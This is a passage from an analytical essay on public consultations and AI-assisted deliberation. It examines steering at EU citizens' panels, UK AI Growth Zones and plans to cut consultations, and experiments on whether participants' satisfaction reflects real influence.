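Petit and Oleart apply the term to two mini-publics that made very little use of AI. Participants in the first held one of their three sessions on a virtual-reality platform, and the organisers of the second tried AI transcription in some groups without success. The case therefore provides evidence about the setting in which governments deploy AI deliberation tools, but almost none about how well the tools work.

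The first was the European Citizens' Panel on Virtual Worlds, which met over three weekends between February and April 2023. The European Commission, the EU's executive, was preparing a strategy on virtual worlds, meaning immersive 3D environments for work, shopping or play. According to the Commission's official report, *European Citizens' Panel on Virtual Worlds* (2023), recruiters in most countries dialled random telephone numbers, and on average 4.46% of people accepted. The 140 people who attended at least one session worked in 12 groups and wrote 23 recommendations. The Commission published its strategy 11 weeks after the last session.

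The Belgian foreign ministry ran the second panel in early 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. Sixty Belgians discussed the future of AI in Europe and produced nine broad "visions". The EU institutions had already agreed on the AI Act, the main law on the subject, in December 2023. Missions Publiques, a consultancy, helped to organise both panels. Before the first panel, it had lobbied the Commission to hold one on technology.

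Petit and Oleart attended all three sessions of both panels and took field notes, though at the Belgian panel they could follow only the French-speaking groups. They also spoke to organisers and participants, sorted the recommendations by theme and listed the experts by type of employer. These methods are a good way to learn how organisers ran the discussions, but they cannot show what participants would have recommended under different organisers, or what the Commission would have done without the panels.

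### How the organisers shaped the discussion

The Commission asked participants how to develop "desirable and fair virtual worlds" but did not ask whether Europe should develop them at all. The Belgian organisers also assumed that AI development would continue, and stressed that Europe was lagging behind the United States and China.

Petit and Oleart found that the information given to participants was thin and favoured business. The first benefit listed in the Commission's briefing booklet was trying on clothes virtually before buying them online. Experts said little about who owns the technology or how much energy and raw material it needs. A director from the carmaker Renault spoke about the company's "industrial metaverse", and the organisers played a three-minute promotional video about it without offering any criticism. At the end of the first weekend, experts answered participants'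 questions alongside a troupe of improv comedians. In the last working session, a participant was still asking what the metaverse was.

Other evidence makes the virtual worlds panel look less one-sided. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Assessing the European Citizens’ Panels* (2023), which Petit co-wrote, compared it with the Commission's panels on food waste and on studying or training abroad. The virtual worlds panel had the widest range of expert voices of the three, including some with opposing views. The speakers on the same day as Renault included people from a consortium of investigative journalists and a civil society group. The panel may still have been poor, even if it was the best of the three in this respect, but it was probably better than a reader of the 2026 article alone would expect.

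The Belgian panel provides stronger evidence of steering. Participants were very critical of AI in the early sessions, and the organisers cited this as a reason for changing the experts in the last session to "re-balance" the discussion. Petit and Oleart add that none of the earlier experts had attacked AI directly. A moderator also cut off a participant who asked why a discussion of AI in war kept returning to Ukraine and left out Israel's use of it against Palestinians. The interruption is weaker evidence than the change of experts, which required planning, because a moderator might interrupt for many reasons, such as lack of time.

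At the food waste panel, the Bertelsmann Stiftung's observers saw Commission experts rewrite one of the recommendations just before the final vote. Participants did not have enough time to discuss the changes.

### What participants asked for and what the Commission did

Petit and Oleart describe the virtual worlds recommendations as business-friendly. They found that more than a quarter concerned research, innovation, development and the labour market, while only one mentioned penalties for companies and only one mentioned binding legislation.

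The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2023) prints the full text, which is tougher than that. At least six of the 23 recommendations centre on binding rules or sanctions for companies. These include proposals to bar providers from the European market if they come from countries that do not respect EU labour law (number 1), require a standardised way of getting users' consent before collecting their data (number 7), pass an EU law on what personal data companies may collect (number 17), and impose sanctions on providers that break new rules on anonymity (number 19).

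In the same document, the Commission says that its strategy addresses five recommendations, "in view of the competences of the Union and available resources". These call for:

- funding for virtual worlds (number 4)
- forums where companies, researchers and officials develop standards together (5)
- teacher training (10)
- research on health effects (14)
- making the EU a strong player in the field (23)

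The Commission was dealing with number 19 through a separate proposal on digital identity. It also says that recent EU laws already reflect many of the safeguards participants wanted.

None of the five comes from the group of six that centre on binding rules. This is only weak evidence that the Commission was selective, because five recommendations picked at random would miss all six about 18% of the time. The treatment of number 14 is more informative. Participants wanted to oblige companies to cooperate with the health research, but the strategy promises the research without that obligation.

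The strategy, the European Commission's *An EU initiative on Web 4.0 and virtual worlds* (2023), has ten actions, two of which draw directly on the panel. The Commission undertakes to promote the panel's eight guiding principles, such as freedom of choice for people who would rather not use virtual worlds. It also promises a "toolbox" explaining people's rights and how to manage their data and virtual identities, and presents this as a response to the panel's recommendations. The toolbox may well be a result of the panel, but only a draft of the strategy from before the panel could confirm this. Most of the other actions concern industry, technical standards, or cooperation between governments.

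The European Commission later made a broader claim on its web page *Laying the Groundwork for Concrete Action*. It says there that the 23 recommendations "directly inspired" the strategy, and it matches later projects to recommendation numbers. Some of these projects address the same topic as the recommendation but fall well short of what participants wanted. Participants asked for an international police institution for virtual worlds (number 8), and the Commission lists an observatory at Europol, the EU's police agency, that monitors risks and opportunities. For the mandatory consent system in number 7, it lists a project that is writing guidance and a code of conduct.

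In a reply to the European Parliament, the European Commission (2024) more plainly used the panel to support an existing position. It said it fully supported making virtual worlds accessible to everyone, in line with a disability strategy that began in 2021, and added that the panel had reached the same principle in recommendation 20.

The format made it easy for the Commission to choose among the recommendations. Participants scored each one from 1 to 6, but the scores were very similar and there was no pass mark, so all 23 went to the Commission with little indication of which mattered most. At the panel on studying abroad, which used a similar vote, participants asked what the voting was for. An AI tool that gives officials 40 unranked themes leaves them just as free to choose the ones they like.

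### Whether the match shows steering

When a panel's recommendations resemble existing policy, the organisers may have steered participants, or participants may have agreed with the policy. The commissioning body may also have highlighted the recommendations that matched the policy and ignored the rest.

Petit and Oleart favour the first explanation. They concede that a match is not a problem in itself, but think it deserves suspicion when the companies affected have lobbied heavily over the policy. Even if lobbying explains where the policy came from, it doesn't explain how 140 people picked largely by random dialling came to support parts of it. They might have their own reasons for wanting Europe to fund its technology firms.

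A match is weak evidence because it is fairly likely under all three explanations. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of steered panels and 70% of unsteered panels produce recommendations that match existing policy. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of steering should raise that estimate to only 56% after seeing a match. A last-minute rewrite by officials is much stronger evidence. If it happens in 20% of steered panels and 2% of unsteered ones, seeing one should raise the same person's estimate from 50% to 91%.

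To separate steering from agreement, researchers would need to know what participants thought before the first session. Better still, they could run a second panel with a broader question and more critical experts, and see whether it reached different conclusions. To tell whether the panel changed the strategy, they would need drafts from before it met. Petit and Oleart report none of these. Their field notes are decent evidence of steering at the Belgian panel and weaker evidence of it at the Commission's.

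The evidence on timing is better. The Bertelsmann Stiftung interviewed officials and concluded that the Commission's proposals were already far advanced when the three panels met, so the recommendations could serve mainly as "affirmation" of decisions already taken. But it also found from the interviews that officials working on food waste had used the food waste panel's results as evidence when choosing between policy options.

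The virtual worlds panel probably had little effect on the direction of the strategy and perhaps some effect on its contents, but the Commission claimed it had more influence than that. This fits the ordinary sense of legitimising a decision made elsewhere, but it does not show that the Commission had ruled out taking participants seriously, which the strict definition of citizenwashing requires.

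### Whether better tools would help

Panels like these are likely to become more common. Petit and Oleart count at least nine EU-funded research projects on deliberative democracy launched between 2023 and 2025, with more than €25 million in total. One of them is called AI4Deliberation.

Oleart, one of the critics of the Habermas Machine mentioned earlier, thinks better tools cannot fix the main fault in the EU's panels. In an essay for the European Democracy Hub, Oleart argues that the panels isolate individuals from political parties, trade unions and campaign groups, and so from mass politics. Those organisations could have kept pressing for the recommendations after the participants went home. Oleart would rather have parliaments organise such exercises, and points to Ireland's assemblies on abortion and same-sex marriage and France's climate convention as examples that shaped public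 debate. Petit and Oleart add that enthusiasm for improvements such as live translation and AI-assisted discussion draws attention away from the economic and political interests behind the technology.

Oleart judges a panel more by how firmly it is connected to wider political debate than by how far it changes a particular policy. This standard differs from genuine influence as defined here. An assembly could fail to change a bill and still start a national debate that defeats the next one.

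Weinberg agrees that the obstacles are political and bureaucratic, but thinks public institutions can overcome them. Agencies would need staff who understand AI and contracts that let them audit a supplier's software. They now often waive that right. Weinberg also wants certification standards and publicly governed open-source platforms.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) is more hopeful about the software. Citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, partly because facilitators and venues are expensive. AI can prompt people to reflect, summarise what they say and moderate their exchanges at a small extra cost per person. In one experiment the paper cites, participants' positions became less extreme after a chatbot asked them to spell out the arguments for their own views, without adding any information.

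Enríquez, Pei and Pentland want AI deliberation tools to preserve people's agency, encourage mutual respect, promote equality, and support citizens' own activity without replacing it. Sceptics object that software carries its makers' values into politics. The reply is that public debate otherwise stays on platforms built to maximise engagement, which are not neutral either. The paper acknowledges that parts of AI-assisted deliberation have worked in carefully designed settings, but that there is not yet evidence that they work reliably across deployments.

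Better software could have fixed some of the problems in the Commission's panels. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's observers found that experts' answers often arrived after the discussion had moved on, and that groups learned very late that their recommendations overlapped. A decent AI assistant could have explained the metaverse in seconds and flagged the overlaps on the first day of drafting. But it would not have widened the Commission's question or held the panel earlier in the process.

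Enríquez, Pei and Pentland would keep AI at a distance from formal decisions. This limit is sensible, but under it a panel could satisfy all four of their principles and still report to officials who had already written the policy. Cheaper tools also lower the cost of consulting people for show. The independent auditors that Weinberg suggests would address this problem more directly, because they could expose a consultation that changed nothing. Oleart's alternative is untested here. The Irish and French assemblies reached a wider public, but they do not show that a European panel run by a parliament would have had more effect on the strategy.

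### When limited influence serves the organiser

Participants can have genuine influence and still help a government avoid a larger challenge. Petit and Oleart cite work by Baogang He and Mark Warren (2011) on "authoritarian deliberation", in which a government that people cannot vote out invites them to deliberate.

Suppose a one-party government lets 200 residents decide whether to spend a town's budget on a road or a sewer. They choose the sewer, and the party builds it. The party would have built the road if they had chosen it, so their influence is genuine by the counterfactual definition, and the town is better off for it. But nobody could propose an independent newspaper or a second party, and the sewer may make the ruling party more popular. Evidence that participants influenced one decision therefore doesn't rule out that the government is using their participation to legitimise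 other decisions they had no say in.

Elected governments can do this on a smaller scale. If the toolbox came from the virtual worlds panel, the Commission can fairly credit citizens with the idea, but the toolbox is not evidence that they endorsed the strategy's plans for industry. An evaluator should therefore compare what participants could change with what the commissioning body says they approved.

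### Signs an observer can check

Contracts, budgets and timetables can show whether a decision was closed beforehand, as described earlier. Someone who attends a panel, or follows an online consultation closely, can also look for signs of what the organiser wants the result for:

- Find out who receives the synthesis first. If it goes to the people drafting the options, ask whether they have changed a draft since reading it. If it goes to the press office and the drafters have never seen it, the organiser is probably using it for show.
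- Get the list of speakers before the first session and compare it with the list for the last. New speakers who answer participants' questions are a good sign. New speakers brought in because participants were too critical are a bad one.
- Save the last version of each recommendation that participants wrote, and compare it with the version they vote on. With an AI tool, save the group statement before and after staff edit it.
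- Ask what the vote can do. If no recommendation can fail and none takes priority, the organiser will be able to choose whichever it prefers.
- Look at how the organiser sorts its follow-up. The European Policy Centre's *In EU Citizens' Panels, the institutions must not leave citizens behind* describes a feedback event after the Conference on the Future of Europe, the exercise that led to the Commission's panels. The EU institutions were to report separately on existing measures, measures they had already proposed, planned actions, and new initiatives that the proposals had inspired. Measures in the first two groups may be exactly what participants wanted, but they are not evidence of influence if they came before the panel.
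- Read what the organiser says about the recommendations it did not adopt. A specific reason for each rejection suggests that somebody considered it. The Commission gave one general reason, competences and resources, for what its strategy covered, so participants whose recommendation was missing could not tell which of the two had ruled it out.

Before the first session, an observer should also write down two or three recommendations that the organiser would dislike. If participants make one of them, the organiser's response will reveal more about participants' influence than its response to a welcome recommendation, because it had no reason of its own to adopt the one it disliked.

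## Deciding whether to deploy, change or refuse

A commissioning body that makes these checks while still planning a consultation can fix many of the faults it finds, so it doesn't usually have to choose between going ahead as planned and cancelling.

| What the checks show | What the commissioning body should do |
|---|---|
| People cannot safely refuse to take part or say what they think | Do not deploy |
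| The decision is closed | Do not consult. Announce the decision, with its date and reasons |
| Only part of the decision is open | Ask about that part, and list what is fixed |
| The decision is open, but nobody with authority has promised to respond | Get a written commitment, or call the exercise research |
| Nobody has verified the AI synthesis | Have people read the responses too, or drop the tool |
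| None of these problems | Deploy, and keep checking until the decision |

More than one row can apply. A council with a partly open decision may also lack a commitment and a tested tool, and it then has to fix all three problems.

Safety comes first because improving a process's remit doesn't protect participants from punishment. An employer might record which staff skipped its listening exercise, or a government might jail people who criticise it online. Removing names may not help much, since a manager can often guess who in a team of 12 wrote a particular comment. In a guide to digital participation platforms for the UN Development Programme and the group People Powered, Stempeck (2025) writes that participation is effective only if it is free, and that taking part in a corrupt system could look like endorsing it.

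Involve, a British participation charity, tells organisers not to seek public input on a decision they have already made. It calls rubber-stamping "no more than a PR exercise" and warns that participants will notice. But a public body with a legal duty to consult cannot just announce its decision. The Gunning principles require it to consult while its proposals are still formative, so it must reopen the decision before consulting.

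An organiser who describes an exercise as research has to tell participants that officials may never use the findings, and gives up the right to present the results as public support.

### A council in an AI Growth Zone

AI Growth Zones are areas of the UK where the government speeds up planning and electricity connections for AI data centres. Suppose ministers have made an English council's area a zone. The council plans to ask residents "What should our AI Growth Zone look like?" and expects about 3,000 comments, which an AI deliberation tool will sort into themes. DSIT's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), a government policy paper, helps show how much of that question is still undecided.

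| Choice | Who decides | What the council should do |
|---|---|---|
| Making the area a zone | National government, which has already decided | Inform residents |
| Data centres that already have planning permission | The planning authority, which has already decided | Inform residents |
| Later data centre applications | Usually the local planning authority, unless ministers take over | Direct residents to the planning process |
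| Up to £5 million for local AI adoption and growth | DSIT, which says it will design schemes with local areas | Consult if DSIT commits to respond |
| Spending the extra business rates | The council | Consult |

Data centres can get planning permission well before the government announces an AI Growth Zone in their area. EuropeanPowell (2026) writes in *Zoned by the Applicants* that ten large data centres in the North East had permission six months before the government announced a zone there. EuropeanPowell is a blogger who advised on a critical report about the zones, but the trade publication Data Centre Review reports something similar. Its article *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* says that many of the projects approved in North Tyneside in 2025 were already in the planning system before the zone existed.

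The most valuable open choice is probably how to spend the business rates, a tax on commercial property. DSIT says councils in English zones will keep all the growth in these rates for 25 years, which could bring in £5 million to £10 million a year for each completed site. One site could therefore raise as much in a year as the scheme's entire £5 million. A council that consulted only on the scheme would leave residents out of the larger decision.

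The council can promise a response on business rates by itself, but for the £5 million it needs a written promise from DSIT. Without one, it should tell residents that it is only collecting requests to pass on. Residents lose nothing by ignoring the invitation.

If the supplier won't let anyone rerun the tool to test it, the council can do without the tool. Staff working at the pace of the Department for Transport's reviewers could read all 3,000 comments in 30 to 150 hours, which is at most about four weeks' work for one person.

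So the council should go ahead with a narrower question, such as "How should we spend the extra business rates from the data centres?" Some residents will still write that they don't want data centres, or that they are worried about the water supply. The council should publish those comments and pass them to its planners, even though they fall outside the remit.

### What to tell participants and when to stop

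Before they contribute, residents should see the council's written commitment. Here it could begin: "The government has made this area an AI Growth Zone, and two data centres have permission. Nothing you write here will change that." Residents also need to know:

- what the software does with their comments, and who reads the originals
- who can see their names, and whether anyone records who declined
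- that the council will not count taking part as support for the data centres
- what would end the consultation early, and who can end it

Participants can lose their influence over a decision after a consultation has opened. If ministers took over a planning application while a council was consulting on it, the council could no longer act on the responses. A signed contract or an election can have the same effect. The organiser should then stop the consultation, tell participants why, and not cite their contributions as support for whatever happens next. The consultation can continue, however, if the new decision-maker agrees in writing to honour the organiser's original commitment to participants.

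Retaliation against participants is a reason to stop at once and secure any records that identify them. A pause is enough if the synthesis fails its tests, or if staff cannot tell large numbers of false responses from real ones.

Participants may notice a problem before the organiser does. Stempeck lists a host's ability to alter or pause a process in response to participants' feedback among the features that give people the most power. The council could let any 50 participants force a review of whether the remit is still accurate. It should write its stopping rules before the launch, because by the halfway point it will have spent money and cancelling will be embarrassing.

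### Who should judge

Commissioning bodies gain credit from holding a consultation and software suppliers get paid for it, so neither is well placed to decide that it shouldn't happen. Outside reviewers can also have a financial interest in its going ahead. The Consultation Institute, a British organisation that trains and advises people who run consultations, sells a seven-stage quality review. Suppose a reviewer selling such a review earns £3,000 for the first stage and £27,000 for the rest. If the reviewer advised the client to cancel after the first stage, they would lose £27,000. A fixed fee, payable whatever the finding, would remove most of the incentive to let the consultation continue.

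Consultation Guru's *Can Ministers deliver their ‘Simplification and Agency’ agenda?* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, proposes a public register of official consultations. A gateway would control which consultations go on it, and people who respond would have legally enforceable rights. Civil Service World's *Involving the public in policymaking can help restore trust* suggests that officials preparing a bill should have to show a cabinet committee how they involved the public, or explain why they didn't, before the bill can go to Parliament. The committee would have the power to hold up a bill, but its members belong to the government that wants the bill passed, and officials might satisfy them by consulting on a decision they had already made.

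A better judge would be someone who doesn't run the consultation, loses nothing if it doesn't happen, and can see the contracts and draft budgets. For a council, this might be its auditor or a scrutiny committee chaired by an opposition councillor. A company has no obvious equivalent, so it would have to appoint an outside panel with a contractual right to publish. The judge should publish a short finding on each row of the table before the consultation opens. The commissioning body could still overrule the judge, but it would have to do so publicly.

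Officials may resist an outside check. In interviews for Connected by Data's *Demand and delivery of public engagement on data and AI* (2026), most of the eight civil servants and participation practitioners described a risk-averse culture, with colleagues afraid of opening their work to public and media scrutiny. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this fear is, but such fear would explain why few departments volunteer for a check.

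### Deliberation without influence

People can gain from deliberating even if no official will act on the result. They may learn about the subject, change their minds before an election or, as Lafont proposes, inform wider public debate. A consultation can also come before there is anything to decide. Consultation Guru points out that the UK's 2024 Change NHS exercise asked about people's priorities and preferences rather than specific proposals.

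These are good reasons to hold an event, but the organiser has to give them in the invitation. A council could honestly write, "We have already chosen the bus route. Come and find out why, and tell us what you think." Some people will stay away, and those who come may be less typical of the town. A council that leaves out the decision because it expects hardly anyone would come is relying on people's mistaken belief that they can change the route. A council also must not promise influence, ignore the results, and then describe the exercise as a valuable chance to learn.

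A residents' association is in a different position. If it surveys the town about the swimming pool after the sale, it may be doing so because the decision has been made and it wants the contract cancelled. It has no power over the pool and doesn't claim to offer participants any. It still has to keep participants safe and report their views accurately. A consultancy that the council pays to run the same survey isn't independent of the council and should follow the table.

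### When refusing leaves people with no voice

If a council cancels a consultation, residents may lose their best chance to speak while companies go on talking to officials. Something like this seems to have happened with AI Growth Zones. In *Zoned Out* (2026), the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption found that the government had held no national public consultation on the zones. It also found that 84% of ministers' stakeholder meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026 were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met no environmental groups and only two community groups, both after deciding to make those groups' areas zones.

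The share of meetings is only a rough measure of influence. Companies that build data centres have practical matters to discuss with the government, such as grid connections, and a meeting may change nothing. DSIT also promised in November 2025 to consult on national planning policy for data centres, though that consultation would come after the government had chosen to create the zones. The timing of the two community meetings is stronger evidence, because both meetings came too late to affect whether the government chose those areas.

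This is a good argument for consulting earlier, but it doesn't justify consulting on the existing zones now unless ministers are willing to withdraw one. Spotlight on Corruption wants a pause on new zones until the government sets strict criteria, and a consultation on those criteria could have some effect. The group also reports that Germany, Canada and Ireland consulted on their data centre strategies and that this led to stronger environmental requirements. The consultations may have helped, but governments that care more about the environment may also be more willing to consult.

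The meetings also suggest a stricter test, under which a decision is at least partly open if ministers are still negotiating its terms with companies. In that case, they shouldn't treat it as closed to residents alone. A body that refuses to consult should therefore publish whom it is still meeting and tell people what they can still do, such as object to a planning application.

### The UK plan to end "box-ticking" consultations

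In September 2026 the UK government announced that it would consult less. Its letter to all ministers, *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (2026), came from the Chancellor, the First Secretary of State and the Attorney General. They want ministers to decide and act by default, and to consult formally only if a statute requires it, if not consulting would be "conspicuously unfair", or if ministers see a good case for it. They want even departments that have promised to consult to reconsider whether to do so.

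The three ministers also plan to repeal many legal duties to consult. An AI tool found about 7,000 of these duties, according to the UK Government's press release *‘Box-ticking’ consultations scrapped to speed up delivery*. The press release gives two examples of wasteful consultation. Duplicate consultations delayed the addition of folic acid to flour by seven years, although the responses were overwhelmingly positive. The government also consulted the public three times between 2019 and 2023 about a law on microchipping cats, including how to define a cat.

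This is the government's own account, and ministers have an interest in blaming procedure for delays. Asking again after a clear yes seems pointless if no realistic answer would have changed the policy. But ministers who were in no hurry may also have found another consultation convenient. *‘The government’s consultation reforms should concern charities’* (Abbott and Fry, 2026) lists consultation "used to justify inaction" as a bad practice. The question about cats also had some purpose, because a law has to specify which animals it covers.

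The letter may change little in law. *Policy Squared?*, an analysis for the Constitution Society (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026), sets out four possible sources of a duty to consult: a statute, a promise, an established practice, and conspicuous unfairness. The ministers accept duties that come from statute or unfairness, so they must want to limit those that come from promises and practice. Courts already interpret both narrowly. A promise has to be clear and unqualified, and even then it creates a duty only if breaking it would be an abuse of power. A practice has to be so well established that it amounts to a promise. Kumar-Banerjee doubts that the proposals will meaningfully narrow the duty or remove the real barriers to efficient government.

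The ministers' criteria also differ from the table's in leaving out whether the decision is still open. A minister could therefore skip consultation while still undecided, and would have to hold any consultation that a statute requires even after making up their mind.

### When cancelling removes a check

Cancelling is more honest than consulting when officials have decided and will not reconsider, or when they already have a clear answer to the same question. Cancelling can also be sensible for very small matters. In the PoliticsHome article *We cannot let the state be slowed by its own procedures*, Lord Hermer, then Attorney General, describes a 2018 consultation on whether a handful of walkers could cross a small ground in Lancashire for two hours every Sunday. In 2023 officials decided they needed to repeat it. They could presumably have asked the walkers and whoever manages the ground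 instead.

The Consultation Institute's *From Consultation by Default to Participation by Design* (2026) supports ending consultations that cannot influence a decision. But before the government removes existing duties, the institute wants it to settle questions including what would trigger participation and who would have to reply.

If the decision is still open, cancelling takes away people's chance to change it. Even if the decision is closed, cancelling can make it harder to hold officials to account. Ellen Clifford could challenge the benefits consultation because the department had held one, and the revealing emails came out in her case. If ministers had announced the changes without consulting, she would first have had to show that they had a duty to consult. Similarly, the Consultation Institute's *What replaces consultation by default?* (2026) argues that public bodies' duty to consider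 equality would survive the end of consultation by default, but officials would lose the routine process that produced evidence for it.

These are poor reasons to hold a consultation whose outcome nobody can influence, because a body can publish the same information without consulting anyone. When it announces a closed decision, it should set out the options it considered, what each would cost, and who would lose out, as a fair consultation paper would have done.

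In *Clearing the consultation sludge is welcome*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Dzimwasha and Hodgkin agree that consultation too often becomes a compliance exercise and warn that urgency can become an excuse for avoiding scrutiny. Abbott and Fry would rather use legislation to improve consultation, including by clarifying how officials may use AI to assess responses. They expect more court cases if ministers rely on informal engagement instead.

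Much depends on which consultation duties the government repeals. Its AI tool could find 7,000 of them in the statute book, but a statute's wording doesn't show whether consulting under it has ever changed a decision. Someone would have to compare the proposals, responses and final decisions from past consultations to find that out.

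## Why satisfied participants do not prove influence

A questionnaire about a consultation measures only whether participants felt they had influence. A council can send one out the same evening, and if 80% of residents reply that it listened to them, the figure will look good in a press release. Finding out whether they influenced the outcome requires tracing what happened to their proposals, which takes much more work.

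Psychologists have long found that people tend to rate a procedure as fairer, and accept its result more readily, when they can give their views. This is called the voice effect. One explanation is that an invitation to speak shows respect. If that is right, people may feel better treated whether or not anyone uses what they say. Testing this requires a situation where some people have more opportunity to speak than others, but none can get the result they want.

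### A vote that everyone lost

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, set up almost exactly this situation. They recruited 181 people living in the United States to vote on three proposals about work: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for domestic over foreign applicants. After each vote, participants saw a decision that went against them. The researchers had scripted it, so a supporter of the higher minimum wage learned that it had failed, and an opponent learned that it had passed. (Strictly speaking, a participant's view did change the result on the screen, but always in the wrong direction, which is what Dahl called negative power.)

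Before voting, about half the participants spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and their views on the three topics. About half of each group also saw a visualisation of the other participants. A language model predicted each person's support for the proposal from their interview, and the visualisation placed them on a line from low to high support. Viewers had to open three profiles with different positions and could listen to clips of those people speaking. The researchers picked the sets of profiles so that average support matched the scripted result.

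The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.71 means the average person who saw the visualisation trusted the decision more than about 76% of those who didn't see it.

| Participants' rating | Effect of the visualisation | Effect of the AI interview |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision came about | 0.77 | No clear effect |
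| Trust in the decision | 0.71 | No clear effect |
| Willingness to abide by it | 0.34 | No clear effect |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 | 0.51 |

The 0.34 and 0.29 figures are less certain than the rest (p = 0.06 for both). The interview results are also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers separately recruited the people who did no interview, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

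None of the four groups had any power to get what they wanted. A satisfaction survey would still have ranked them, and an organiser could easily have mistaken the ranking for a difference in influence. The process went against every participant three times, yet one who did the interview but never saw the visualisation told the researchers, "I did feel heard... I really did". Another, who had neither the interview nor the visualisation, did not feel heard, although the outcome was no worse for them.

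The visualisation made people more willing to trust decisions they still disagreed with, but their support for the policies barely changed.

In interviews afterwards, one participant who had not seen the visualisation correctly described the process as "rigged". Another, who had seen it, at first suspected that the vote percentages were not real, but concluded that the profiles were genuine after hearing a recording of their own voice. The profiles were genuine, but the researchers had selected them to fit a result fixed in advance, so accurate details about real people made a false result easier to believe.

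Fulay and colleagues had a good reason for the script. People examine a procedure most closely when they lose, and the team wanted to know whether a better procedure could help losers accept the result. They regard the increase in trust as encouraging, and it is if the tool is attached to an honest vote. But the same increase shows that an evaluator cannot judge whether a vote was honest from how much participants trust it.

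The visualisation also raised trust less among people who had done the interview, by about 0.18 standard deviations compared with 0.71 among those who had not. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had given an interview felt more invested and so reacted worse when the decision went against them. The finding is tentative because each group had only 42 to 48 people, but it fits a body of evidence that asking people for their views can make things worse.

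### When people learn that officials ignored them

*Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) describes an experiment by Hibbing and Theiss-Morse in which one player divided $20 between himself and another person. He was working with the researchers and always kept $17, whatever the other person said. Some recipients were able to speak to him first. They rated him as less fair, and were less satisfied with the decision, than recipients who had stayed silent.

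Van Dijk and Lefevere tested whether the wider public reacts the same way to a mini-public. In June and July 2020, 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, read one of five versions of a made-up newspaper article about how the Flemish government had spent an extra €10 million on transport. In three versions, the government had asked 50 randomly chosen citizens for advice and then adopted both, one or neither of the two measures they recommended. In the other two, there was no citizens' panel, and the government decided alone or after consulting experts and interest groups.

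Respondents rated what they had read on seven-point scales. The results below compare each version with the one in which the government decided by itself:

| What the government did with the advice | Fairness of the process | Willingness to accept the decision | Trust in the government on transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted both measures | +0.64 | +0.45 | +0.20 |
| Adopted neither | −0.64 | −0.53 | −0.26 |

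So a government that rejected the advice did worse than one that never asked for it. Respondents thought the process was less fair even when they liked the measures the government chose instead. Adopting one of two measures also seemed to lower support, by between 0.15 and 0.32 points, although Van Dijk and Lefevere treat this result as exploratory. It is worth confirming because governments often adopt only part of a mini-public's advice.

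The respondents were volunteers from an online panel, and they were more likely to be male, older, educated and interested in politics than the population of Flanders as a whole. They were judging a fictional panel, so none of them had taken part in it. People who had spent three weekends writing recommendations might react more strongly to a rejection, or might be more understanding if they had seen how hard the choice was. The article didn't give the government's reasons, so the experiment cannot show how much a good explanation would have helped.

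*Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) found a milder reaction in a similar survey experiment with 1,309 people in Ireland. Mini-publics made decisions seem more legitimate to the public, but most of that benefit disappeared if decision-makers did not follow the recommendations. Both experiments found that rejecting recommendations hurts a government, but they differ on whether it leaves the government worse off than if it had never asked for them.

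Employees may also suspect that a manager who asks for their views does not intend to use them. At a Dutch healthcare organisation, 137 employees answered a survey about how often they could have a say, whether their managers took account of it, and how often they spoke up. Employees with more opportunity to speak generally spoke up more, but the link was weaker among those who thought their managers disregarded what they said. Employees who spoke up less also reported more conflict in their teams. These are correlations from a single survey at one organisation, and team conflict may discourage people from speaking up. The results are evidence that being ignored reduces the benefit of having a say, but weaker evidence that it leaves employees worse off than colleagues who were never asked.

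### Why a say without an effect can please or anger people

These results are compatible, mainly because people react to what they know. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, participants appeared to have lost a vote to people like themselves, and they had no indication that the organisers had fixed it. Readers of the Flemish article were told that the government had chosen something else.

A single consultation can leave participants satisfied at first and angry later. Suppose the council that sold its swimming pool surveys the 9,000 residents just after publishing its summary of their views. They recognise what they said, and most report that the council listened. A week later, a local newspaper prints the sale contract and its date. The same survey now gets furious answers, although the residents had no influence at the time of either survey.

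Organisers can therefore improve their scores by sending out the questionnaire before the decision is public. Those who disregard participants' input may also go unnoticed for some time. At the Dutch healthcare organisation, 14 managers reported disregarding staff input slightly more than the staff thought they did (an average of 2.5 on a seven-point scale, against 2.1). The sample is very small, but the managers had no obvious reason to exaggerate this fault. A manager who asks for views every month and never uses them will presumably find it harder to keep up the impression that they matter than a council that consults once about a pool.

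People may also care about what the decision-maker stands to gain. The player who kept $17 was plainly serving himself. In *How voice shapes reactions to impartial decision makers* (2013), the decision-maker was impartial, and people who could state their opinion before the decision treated the decision-maker more kindly afterwards, whatever the decision was. A council that earns money from a land sale looks more like the player who kept $17, while a panel of judges looks more like the impartial decision-maker. This is only a plausible interpretation, because the two experiments also differed in other ways.

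### Approval depends on agreement more than influence

The Flemish respondents knew whether the government had adopted the panel's recommendations, but not whether the panel had caused it to do so. If the government had already planned to build cycle lanes before the panel recommended them, the newspaper article would have read the same, and respondents would presumably have been just as pleased. The 0.64-point rise in perceived fairness was a response to the decision matching the recommendations.

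A government that wants approval can therefore get it easily by convening a panel on a subject where it expects the panel to agree with it, then adopting every recommendation. A government that asks an open question takes a bigger risk. Residents who ask the second bus council for route B have real influence, but if they get A anyway, the Flemish evidence suggests that they would think the process less fair than if the council had never asked them.

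Evaluators who rely on satisfaction scores can overestimate or underestimate participants' influence. Participants may give high scores because the decision happened to match what they wanted or because the interview was pleasant, and they may give low scores after a consultation that came close to changing the decision.

### The AI penalty

People also have opinions about AI, and these can affect their ratings before a consultation starts. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany, with quotas to match the adult population. Each respondent read about six tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as summarising contributions or keeping discussion civil, with three randomly attributed to AI and three to humans. After each description, respondents rated how interested they would be in taking part and how good they thought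 the deliberation would be.

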